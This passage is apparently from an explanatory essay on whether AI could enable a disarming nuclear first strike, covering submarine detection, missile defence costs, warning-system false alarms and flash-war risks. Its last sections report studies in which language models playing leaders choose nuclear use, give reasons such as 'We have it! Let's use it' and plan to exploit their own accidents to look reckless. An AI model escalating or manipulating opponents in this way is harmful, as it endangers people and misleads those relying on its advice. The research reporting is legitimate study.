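To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find and track its rival's submarines and mobile launchers. It would then have to hit them and the missile silos at nearly the same moment, delay any order to retaliate, and intercept the missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks states have failed to do all this mainly because it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors runs out of money first. But if AI did most of the engineering and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, stopping a missile would cost less than building one.

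Pimpale supports this with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. Even if AI did all that work for nothing, the companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they spend now. Cutting costs tenfold would also require much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper, and gives the example of a device that measures which way a satellite is facing. The device can sell for over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

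Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a state with a big enough lead would need two to five years to build the whole system. Pimpale expects AI to handle software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. This may be too cautious, because AI agents already often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Pimpale is less sure about mass production, because factory workers learn much of what they know by practice and never write it down.

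### Finding submarines

Radar waves and light fade quickly in seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that two occasionally collide because neither crew has heard the other. Stefanick (2025) observes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the distance at which one submarine can hear another seems to be shrinking despite better sonar. According to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), warming oceans will shorten that distance further in most areas.

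AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues. A program might compare sonar recordings with magnetic readings, intercepted messages and satellite images of the sea surface, and detect a pattern that human analysts would miss. But more sensitive detection produces more false alarms. Suppose a navy divides 50 million square kilometres of ocean into 500,000 squares and searches for ten submarines. If its system wrongly reports a submarine in 1 per cent of the empty squares, it will produce about 5,000 false alarms. The navy could require stronger evidence, but it would then miss more real submarines.

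Pimpale's main hope is satellites, which could search the whole ocean without a known starting point. Radar satellites might detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, though only if the submarine is fairly shallow or fast. Other satellites could shine lasers into the water and time the reflections, which would reveal even a stationary submarine up to about 200 metres down, except where clouds or sea ice block the laser.

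Depth is a serious problem for lasers too. If light loses 3 per cent of its strength per metre, as it might in clear ocean water, about 0.2 per cent would survive the round trip to a submarine 100 metres down. At 200 metres, about 0.0005 per cent would survive. Neither figure includes the further loss from light that the submarine absorbs or scatters in other directions.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies proposed for detecting submarines and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, would improve detection. That improvement would be gradual, and Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. According to an earlier summary of the research from the MIT Laboratory for Nuclear Security and Policy, quantum sensors do not address the current technical limits, and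 satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

Pimpale could answer that a state with much better AI might make those advances. Nobody can rule this out, but the argument would then depend on inventions that do not exist yet. Pimpale accepts that no known method is decisive and that a search would need to combine several.

Finding submarines depends as much on geography as on sensors. In the Cold War the United States tracked many Soviet submarines because they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where American microphones lay on the seabed. American submarines, by contrast, have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Cote (2019) found that earlier fears that submarines would become easy to find had been unfounded for American ones, and argued that how easily a submarine can be found depends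 on whose it is, who is hunting it and where.

Chinese and Russian submarines stay closer to home, in waters that their own ships, aircraft and mines protect. This leaves less sea to search but puts the hunters in more danger. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help the submarines' owners more than the hunters, because a navy can install and repair equipment more easily near its own coast. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

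China is trying to make submarines easier to find in nearby seas. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, described its plans in *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), his testimony to a US congressional commission. The planned network includes seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with AI to combine their data. Horowitz said it was still in research and prototyping. He thought it could eventually threaten American submarines, especially near Taiwan, but that AI was unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating underwater is so difficult.

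### Keeping track of moving targets

One sighting is not enough to destroy a submarine, because the submarine keeps moving. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge could destroy a submarine within about 3.6 kilometres. A submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in half an hour, roughly the flight time of a long-range missile. Unless the attacker can update the missile's aim in flight, the submarine will be outside that radius when the missile arrives.

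Underwater drones could follow submarines more cheaply than crewed vessels can. China is testing two designs about 40 metres long, and Horowitz cites a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres for one of them. Travelling that far at 10 kilometres an hour would take 77 days, about as long as a submarine patrol. But the drone would have to stay quiet, make its own decisions and report its position without being detected. A submarine's captain could also lead it past friendly warships or sensors that could detect it, a practice that Soviet crews called "delousing".

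Missile trucks are easier to find. Russia and China normally keep them in known garrisons and would send them out in a crisis. Radar satellites can detect trucks through cloud and at night, and the United States plans to launch the first of a new group of these satellites in 2028. Winter-Levy pointed out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives other countries pictures for training AI to recognise them.

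Ten minutes after it was last seen, a missile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of 140 square kilometres. After half an hour the area would be about 1,260 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would narrow it. According to Pimpale, radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, so unless coverage became continuous, the crew could also wait under cover and move between passes.

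The owner of the mobile launchers could respond within months by covering roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and adding cloth to block cameras. It could also build decoys. These measures are cheap compared with a fleet of satellites, but they help only if the owner knows it needs them. Pimpale therefore thinks an attacker would gain most by developing its satellites in secret. China would not face these countermeasures if it attacked the United States, which has no mobile launchers on land.

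### Hitting everything at once

Silos do not move, but a country can launch the missiles in them before an attack arrives. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. Pimpale doubts that leaders could detect such an attack, understand it and order a response in that time.

The number of targets is also large. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press described a hypothetical American attack on Russia with 799 aiming points and 2,890 warheads, more than the 1,770 or so that the United States now has deployed. Better accuracy would reduce the number needed and allow smaller explosions. The distance at which a bomb can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy could in principle allow a bomb a thousand times weaker. Pimpale thinks this could reduce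 deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

Pimpale considers a surprise attack most feasible in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and missile trucks are in their garrisons. But leaders have the least reason to attack then. In a crisis they might fear an attack themselves, though by then the rival's weapons would already be dispersing. A peacetime strike would also take months of preparation by several military services, and a leak could put the rival on alert. The scenario is therefore mostly one of preventive attack, by a state that wants to use its lead before losing it.

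### The ten-submarine calculation

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60 per cent.

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker needs about a 99.5 per cent chance against each.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Average number that survive |
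|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

Even a 95 per cent success rate is hard to reach, because the attacker has to succeed at every stage. If it has a 98 per cent chance at each of three stages (finding a submarine, following it until the attack and then sinking it), the combined chance is only 94 per cent. A single survivor matters a great deal, since an American submarine carries 80 to 100 warheads.

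The outcomes would probably not be independent. The attacker might rely on one kind of sensor, which might work against every submarine or against none. If it has a 95 per cent chance of working, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all ten, compared with about 60 per cent if the outcomes were independent. But failure would be much worse, because all ten would survive in the other 5 per cent of cases. With independent outcomes, three or more would survive only about 1 per cent of the time.

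A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the defender has a secret way to defeat the sensor, in which case every submarine escapes. Otherwise the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The overall chance of destroying any one submarine is still about 95 per cent, but the chance of destroying all ten is now 87 per cent. However much the attacker improves its weapons, it can't raise that chance above 96 per cent without ruling out the secret countermeasure.

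Timing can also link the outcomes of the attacks, because if one happens a few minutes early, the other crews may hear of it and dive, scatter or fire. The defending country can make a shared failure less useful to the attacker by varying its submarines' designs and patrol areas and by keeping some weapons on land. A breakthrough against one kind of weapon would then leave others untouched.

### Cutting the command links

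An attacker that could not destroy every weapon might try to stop the order to fire the rest. Leaders have to receive a warning, decide what it means and send authenticated orders, and crews then have to launch. A delay at any point could give the attacker time to destroy more silos and missile trucks.

80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview summary, treats a cyberattack as the most plausible way to interrupt this process. A bunker 700 metres underground may survive a bomb, but it still needs networks to communicate with the missiles. Pimpale points to Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. AI could probably find flaws in nuclear networks too, but Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over the networks completely and expects confusion or delay instead.

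An attacker would struggle to know whether its cyberattack would work. Testing it on the real network could reveal the flaw it exploits, and the defender would repair it. The defender might also mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. A cyberattack that delayed retaliation by half an hour would help against missiles in silos but do little against a submarine that could fire the next day.

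Killing the leaders would also cause a delay while authority passed to someone else, which Pimpale guesses would take 5 to 15 minutes. But the attacker would badly need someone who could surrender or order the surviving submarines to hold their fire, and killing the leaders would leave nobody able to do either.

### Golden Dome and the missiles that survive

The fewer missiles survive a first strike, the less missile defence the attacker needs. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. Pimpale estimates that each has a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at the same warhead would raise this to about 96 per cent if their failures were independent. At four per warhead, the United States could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all of them. Decoys would make interception harder.

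President Trump's planned national missile defence, Golden Dome, would add interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, before the warheads and decoys separate. But a satellite in low orbit passes over any one place only briefly, so a country needs a great many to keep enough within reach.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system like this would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*). The estimate assumed 7,800 satellites, which could engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years.

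Pimpale imagines 100,000 orbital interceptors for about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. At the CBO's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, they could engage about 128 missiles at once, which might be enough after a successful first strike. But the CBO's price is 110 times higher. Pimpale's examples of savings in engineering and parts fall far short of explaining the difference, so this is the least convincing part of the argument.

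The Pentagon also disputes the CBO's figure. Reuters' *US expands Golden Dome cost estimate to $185 billion* (2026) quotes the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, on outside estimators: "They're not estimating what I'm building." The estimates may differ partly because he is not committed to orbital interceptors. He called them the programme's riskiest element, and according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026), he told Congress in April that the final design might leave them out because of their cost.

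Work on space-based interceptors continues. Defense Daily's *Space Force Awards $3.2 Billion To 12 Companies For Space-Based Interceptor Work* reports contracts for prototypes, and Jamison's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (2026) describes the first planned tests. In DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), from November, an official says the programme is moving ahead with money Congress has already approved. Later funding is less certain. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) notes that the government asked for over $17 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill and only $400 million through the Pentagon's annual budget.

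In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) argue that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. The number of satellites needed depends heavily on how long a missile's engines burn, so a rival with faster-burning missiles could force the United States to launch many more. Pimpale admits that a rival would see orbital interceptors going up years before they were ready, which makes them a poor fit for a surprise attack.

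### An attack nobody can rehearse

Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly argue that a state would struggle to be confident in a first strike, because it can test a sensor or a missile but not a complete strike on its rival. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on the basis of an AI system's report that it had located every target. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust such a report, since the rival might have decoys or hiding places that the system had failed to identify.

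Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that destroying 95 per cent of a rival's arsenal would not be enough. If 5 per cent of warheads survived, China would still have 30 of its 600 or so, and Russia would have 220 of its 4,400. The United States does not currently have enough interceptors to fire four at each of even 30 warheads. They also point out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not want to be seen as aggressors.

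This is a strong argument against an attack in peacetime. Pimpale replies that the leading state might not need to attack at all, because a rival that believed it could be disarmed might give in to threats. But such threats also depend on confidence that a strike would work. A rival that had doubts could refuse to give in, and the leading state would then have to back down or launch a strike that might fail.

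A leader who would not strike first in peacetime might do so in a crisis. Using Ellsberg's formula, suppose that being struck first would mean a loss of 100, and that striking first would mean a loss of 10 if it destroyed everything and 90 if even one submarine survived. With a 60 per cent chance of complete success, the expected loss from striking first is about 42. No sensible leader would accept that in peacetime, but one who saw a 50 per cent chance of being attacked would expect to lose 50 by waiting, and might strike first. If the chance of complete success rose to 95 per cent, the expected loss from striking first would fall to 14, and a leader might strike if the chance of being attacked seemed higher than 14 per cent.

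Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that fast progress in AI could create dangerous periods in which one state's weapons are exposed and it has not yet adapted. They expect militaries to adopt new technology more slowly than laboratories produce it, which would give the threatened state time to adapt. But they note that other states might not be able to detect improvements in AI analysis of existing satellite images, so a state could be exposed without knowing it, or feel exposed when it is not.

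### What a threatened state might do

Governments plan years ahead, so a state might react to this danger long before the technology worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, part of a May roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, Horowitz (2026) argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability largely determines how much risk it will take with AI in its nuclear forces. A confident state can keep people in charge and wait for reliable information, while one that fears being disarmed may accept a faster but less reliable system. Horowitz admits there is hardly any evidence yet to test this, but it is consistent with Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons and America's reluctance to build them.

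The simplest response is to build more weapons. China had slightly more than 200 warheads in 2020, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030. Its reasons for expanding go well beyond AI, but a larger force is harder to disarm. In the submarine example, putting 20 submarines to sea instead of ten would cut the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 60 per cent to 36 per cent. Pimpale expects new submarines to take five to seven years to build, even with AI's help. A country can send more of its existing submarines to sea much sooner, though its crews and vessels will wear out faster. Any build-up may also feed an arms race, especially if the new weapons are accurate enough to threaten silos.

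Hiding weapons better has fewer drawbacks. Netting and decoys protect a state's missiles without giving it new ways to attack, so they should calm a crisis. But they also make arms control harder, as hangars for bombers do. Destroying the rival's satellites would also hide the state's launchers, but in a crisis the rival might take that as the first move of a nuclear attack.

A state could instead plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles before the attacker's warheads land. This costs little if the state already has radars and satellites, and it makes silos a much less attractive target. But it leaves only minutes for an irreversible decision, and there may not be enough time if the attacker fires from nearby submarines. American officials have long kept the option open while preferring to wait for confirmed explosions. Russia's 2024 policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has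 reliable information about a massive air or missile attack crossing its border, and China has been building satellites and radars for a quick response. If one state shortens its decision time, its rival may do the same, as in Schelling's spiral of false alarms.

Delegating launch authority addresses the danger that leaders will be killed or cut off. Britain's prime minister writes a sealed letter for each missile submarine, telling its commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. This works well because the submarine is hard to find and the commander has days to find out what has happened. Giving the same authority to the commander of an exposed missile base would be more dangerous, because that commander might have to choose between firing at once and losing the missiles.

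The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. According to most accounts, the system monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and tried to contact the military leadership. If nobody answered, it passed the authority to launch to officers elsewhere and fired rockets that broadcast the order to the missile forces. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. A retired Soviet general later said planners had considered a fully automatic version but rejected it as too likely to start a war by accident. Russia reportedly still has the system.

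Perimeter can make a crisis safer. Leaders who trust it don't have to launch on a doubtful warning, because others can retaliate if they die. It also gives an attacker less reason to target the leaders. But it can't protect the missiles, so it is useful only if enough of them survive. It is also dangerous if an accident or a conventional attack sets off its sensors and cuts communications at the same time, because the silence would look like proof that the leaders were dead. More automation would make that mistake harder to stop.

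The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but not enough, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold each other to it. A person could technically remain in charge while having only a minute to approve what a computer recommends. Horowitz suggests a wider agreement on human control, but expects that the states least sure they could retaliate would be the least willing to sign.

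A treaty could also limit the weapons and satellites that make a first strike possible. Pimpale doubts that the state leading in AI would accept one, since only its rival would seem to benefit. But the leader would benefit too if the limits persuaded its rival not to launch on warning, because a false alarm could lead the rival to start a war that destroys the leader's cities as well as its own.

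## Automated escalation: false alarms, trading crashes and simulated crises

Launching on warning is dangerous because warnings are sometimes wrong. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems both gave false alarms of attack, and each time people found the mistake before anyone fired. Some analysts fear that faster weapons and automated decisions will leave people too little time to catch such mistakes.

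### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations with the United States were unusually bad because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a malfunction, and he was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds, which looked like the flames of rocket engines.

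Petrov later said he had expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the warning system was new, and Soviet ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. Even so, he recalled thinking the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. That may overstate the danger, because Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors could have waited for radar confirmation. But they would have had only minutes to decide, with an officer telling them that the attack was real.

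The United States had similar scares. In November 1979 someone accidentally loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack into the warning system, and screens showed many incoming missiles. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

### Time for a second opinion

Altmann and Sauer point out that people had time for these checks because bombers and cruise missiles took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes, depending on where they were launched.

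A second, independent source can greatly change the estimated likelihood of an attack. Suppose satellites and radar each detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and each raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. The table shows how likely an attack is, given what the sensors report.

| | In a quiet period | In a severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Satellites report an attack | 1% | 91% |
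| Satellites report an attack, radar shows nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Satellites and radar both report an attack | 91% | over 99.9% |

In the severe crisis, the satellite alarm alone raises the danger of attack above 90 per cent, the threshold at which even a state facing secure retaliation would gain by striking first. A few minutes later, a blank radar screen lowers it to 9 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent threshold that applies when a first strike can disarm the opponent. Secure forces help mainly by letting a government wait for the radar.

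The numbers depend on the two sensors making their mistakes independently. A single AI program that combined satellite and radar data might undermine that independence, because an error in the program could affect its reading of both. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train such a program on simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones. An enemy or a third party might also feed it false data.

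The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 offers another check. A leader can ask the other side what is happening, though the answer may be a lie. No well-known account of the 1983 alarm mentions anyone using the hotline.

People also have to be willing to doubt the machine. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology more than its performance justifies at first, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for errors. Later the technology may become better than its users think. Petrov was suspicious of Oko partly because it was new, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years might not have been suspicious.

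Horowitz also gives reasons to expect caution. Armed forces test their equipment strictly, and leaders usually want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates. A government that understands how badly an automated warning system could fail has good reason not to rely on one. It is more reasonable to expect this caution from states that are confident they could retaliate.

### The flash-war argument

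A "flash war" is fighting that starts and spreads through automated reactions before people can intervene. Unlike a surprise attack by a swarm, it begins without anyone deciding to fight.

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous weapons close together during a political crisis. Each side's software has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, by evading or by firing back before it loses its weapons. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could make one swarm fire, and the other would then be responding to a real attack.

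In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' automated pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million within weeks. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the pattern and worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each full round raised the price by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a $50 book costs more than $20 million after 55 rounds. Neither rule was absurd by itself, and testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

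The same arithmetic gives a simple model of escalation. Suppose one side answers each unit of force with *a* units, and the other answers with *b*. After *n* rounds, the original level of force has been multiplied by

(*a* × *b*)^*n*.

If the product *a* × *b* is less than 1, the exchange dies down. If both sides answer with 10 per cent more force than they receive, the product is 1.21 and the level of force grows about 45-fold in 20 rounds. Diplomats have nearly three weeks to stop this growth if each round takes a day, but only 20 seconds if each round takes a second.

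Neither government can calculate the product beforehand, because it knows only its own number. It could test its software against a guess at the enemy's, but the enemy has good reason to keep the real program secret and may change it at the last moment. Real swarms would also respond in more complicated ways than those in this model.

One side can still prevent the spiral by itself. If the enemy answers each unit of force with 1.5, a side that answers with 0.6 brings the product down to 0.9. But if the attack is real and deliberate, that side may lose weapons it could have saved by firing faster. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would leave lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than people could react, such as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might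 force it to reconsider.

A flash war between swarms would not automatically become nuclear. The swarms would run out of weapons or targets, and leaders could then stop the fighting. But by then they might have lost ships and crews without knowing who fired first. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI-enabled actions below the level of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major one without the intermediate steps that normally give governments time to negotiate.

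No publicly known battle has begun this way. The closest military evidence comes from mistakes by one side's automated systems. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified each plane as a missile. People were supervising the batteries but had very little time to check the system's identifications.

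### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets provide better evidence that automated systems can trigger each other, because programs constantly trade with each other. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points (about 9 per cent) and recovered much of the loss within about 20 minutes.

According to the American market regulators' joint report on the crash, a fund manager had started a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of futures, contracts whose value follows an index of share prices. The program set its pace of selling by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to each other, passing 27,000 back and forth in 14 seconds. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

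A safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the futures began to recover. Some shares still traded at absurd prices, including one cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators have since strengthened these "circuit breakers", which suspend trading when prices move too far. However, Altmann and Sauer reported in 2017 that small crashes still occurred every day.

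The crash supports part of the flash-war argument. It shows that programs can cause a sudden collapse that none of their owners wanted, and that a very short pause can help stop it. Deception might also contribute to such a collapse. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the next year, though economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

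But the pause worked because everyone traded under the exchange's rules and the exchange could stop them all at once. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that states have no such common authority. A government could program its own weapons to pause but could not make the enemy's weapons do the same, and no one could undo the sinking of a ship afterwards.

The comparison may also exaggerate the danger. Traders lose money if their programs are slow, so they have a constant reason to let the programs act without human approval. A navy can spend months near a rival's ships without firing, and it can order its weapons to hold fire unless a person approves. The flash crash is therefore evidence of how a runaway reaction might develop once two sides have automated their responses, but it provides little evidence of how likely they are to automate them.

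### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, escalate when they play the part of a government or its adviser. These experiments involve slower decisions than a flash war would, since the models have time to write out their reasoning.

In an influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model play eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

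The four models with safety training rarely used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, while nuclear attacks made up between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A version of GPT-4 without this training chose them about 7 per cent of the time and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." All five models tended to build up their armed forces, and some runs escalated suddenly, in ways the researchers found no pattern to predict.

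Later models have played more detailed war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 two-player games, with 329 turns in total, as leaders of nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, both players announced their intentions and then simultaneously chose actions, which did not have to match what they had announced.

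At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model made a concession, although eight of the listed actions were concessions. When one player made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed down to a lower level only a quarter of the time.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

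Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The player who chose the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A real leader who used nuclear weapons would risk more than a player, who could only lose the game. However, the rules do not fully explain the escalation, since two copies of GPT-5.2 once played 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear posturing.

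Payne also included accidents. Each nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe than the player intended, and the opponent did not know that this was an accident. Two of the three all-out wars resulted from such accidents. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

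The rules set a 10 per cent risk of an accident for each nuclear action, so about two-thirds of games with ten such actions would have at least one accident. Some models produced plans to exploit their own accidents, on the grounds that these would make them look reckless to the opponent. A government that expected such behaviour would have reason to doubt a rival's claim that an attack was a mistake.

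### The same model in three experiments

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study from CSIS and Scale AI published in August 2026, gives a much calmer picture. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the wording and the country the model advised to produce 9,514 questions, and asked each model every question five times.

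Half the scenarios were about escalation. The models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats between 8 and 22 per cent of the time.

This study and Payne's both tested GPT-5.2. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also tested it, along with eight other models. Touchent gave the models a single decision in a board game where only one side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

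| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis of many turns | In 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | In under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game without retaliation | In 93 to 100% of runs |

The percentages are not quite comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. Still, they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 cautious or aggressive in general.

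Smaller changes, such as a change of language, also matter. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones when the two sides were evenly placed. In another version, where its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs when given no instruction about language, 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, and 93 per cent when told to write out its analysis in English. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language.

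In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of the variation between countries may reflect their real policies. A quarter of the answers the researchers examined for China, for example, referred to its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

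Even identical questions produced different advice. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and ten officers ask it separately, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will see that advice.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as a reason for optimism. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model that had little safety training. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its answers less random cut it by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

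The result shows that users, including careless or aggressive ones, have some control. Instructions can also backfire. In an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5, adding a president's orders to protect American lives and ships and to avoid escalation made the model more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

### What the games show about real decisions

That experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), is the only one of these studies that directly compares models with humans. It gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Partway through, an American autonomous weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Three GPT models then simulated teams of experts in the same crisis, 80 times for each setting tested.

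The players could choose among 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The two newer models chose more often than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, though all three more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. The models were poor at imitating people. Their simulated discussions contained hardly any disagreement, and whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

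None of this shows that a language model would start a nuclear war, since no government is known to have given one the power to launch. The games also do not predict what human leaders would do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to explore theories of international relations, but it is not meant to show that they behave as leaders or states do. Payne hopes such games can be used to study crises, but only once researchers know where the models' reasoning differs from people's.

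The games are more informative about the advice leaders might receive. Jensen and colleagues cite a March 2026 *Washington Post* report that described Anthropic's Claude as central to the American campaign in Iran. A model that summarises intelligence or drafts options could influence a decision without making it, especially if tired officials stop checking its work. The inconsistency between repeated answers is the strongest evidence here, because it doesn't depend on whether the scenarios are realistic. Nobody has yet given the same questions to human experts, who might disagree with each other just as often.

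### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea have not. These statements include the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. None of them includes a way for other states to check compliance.

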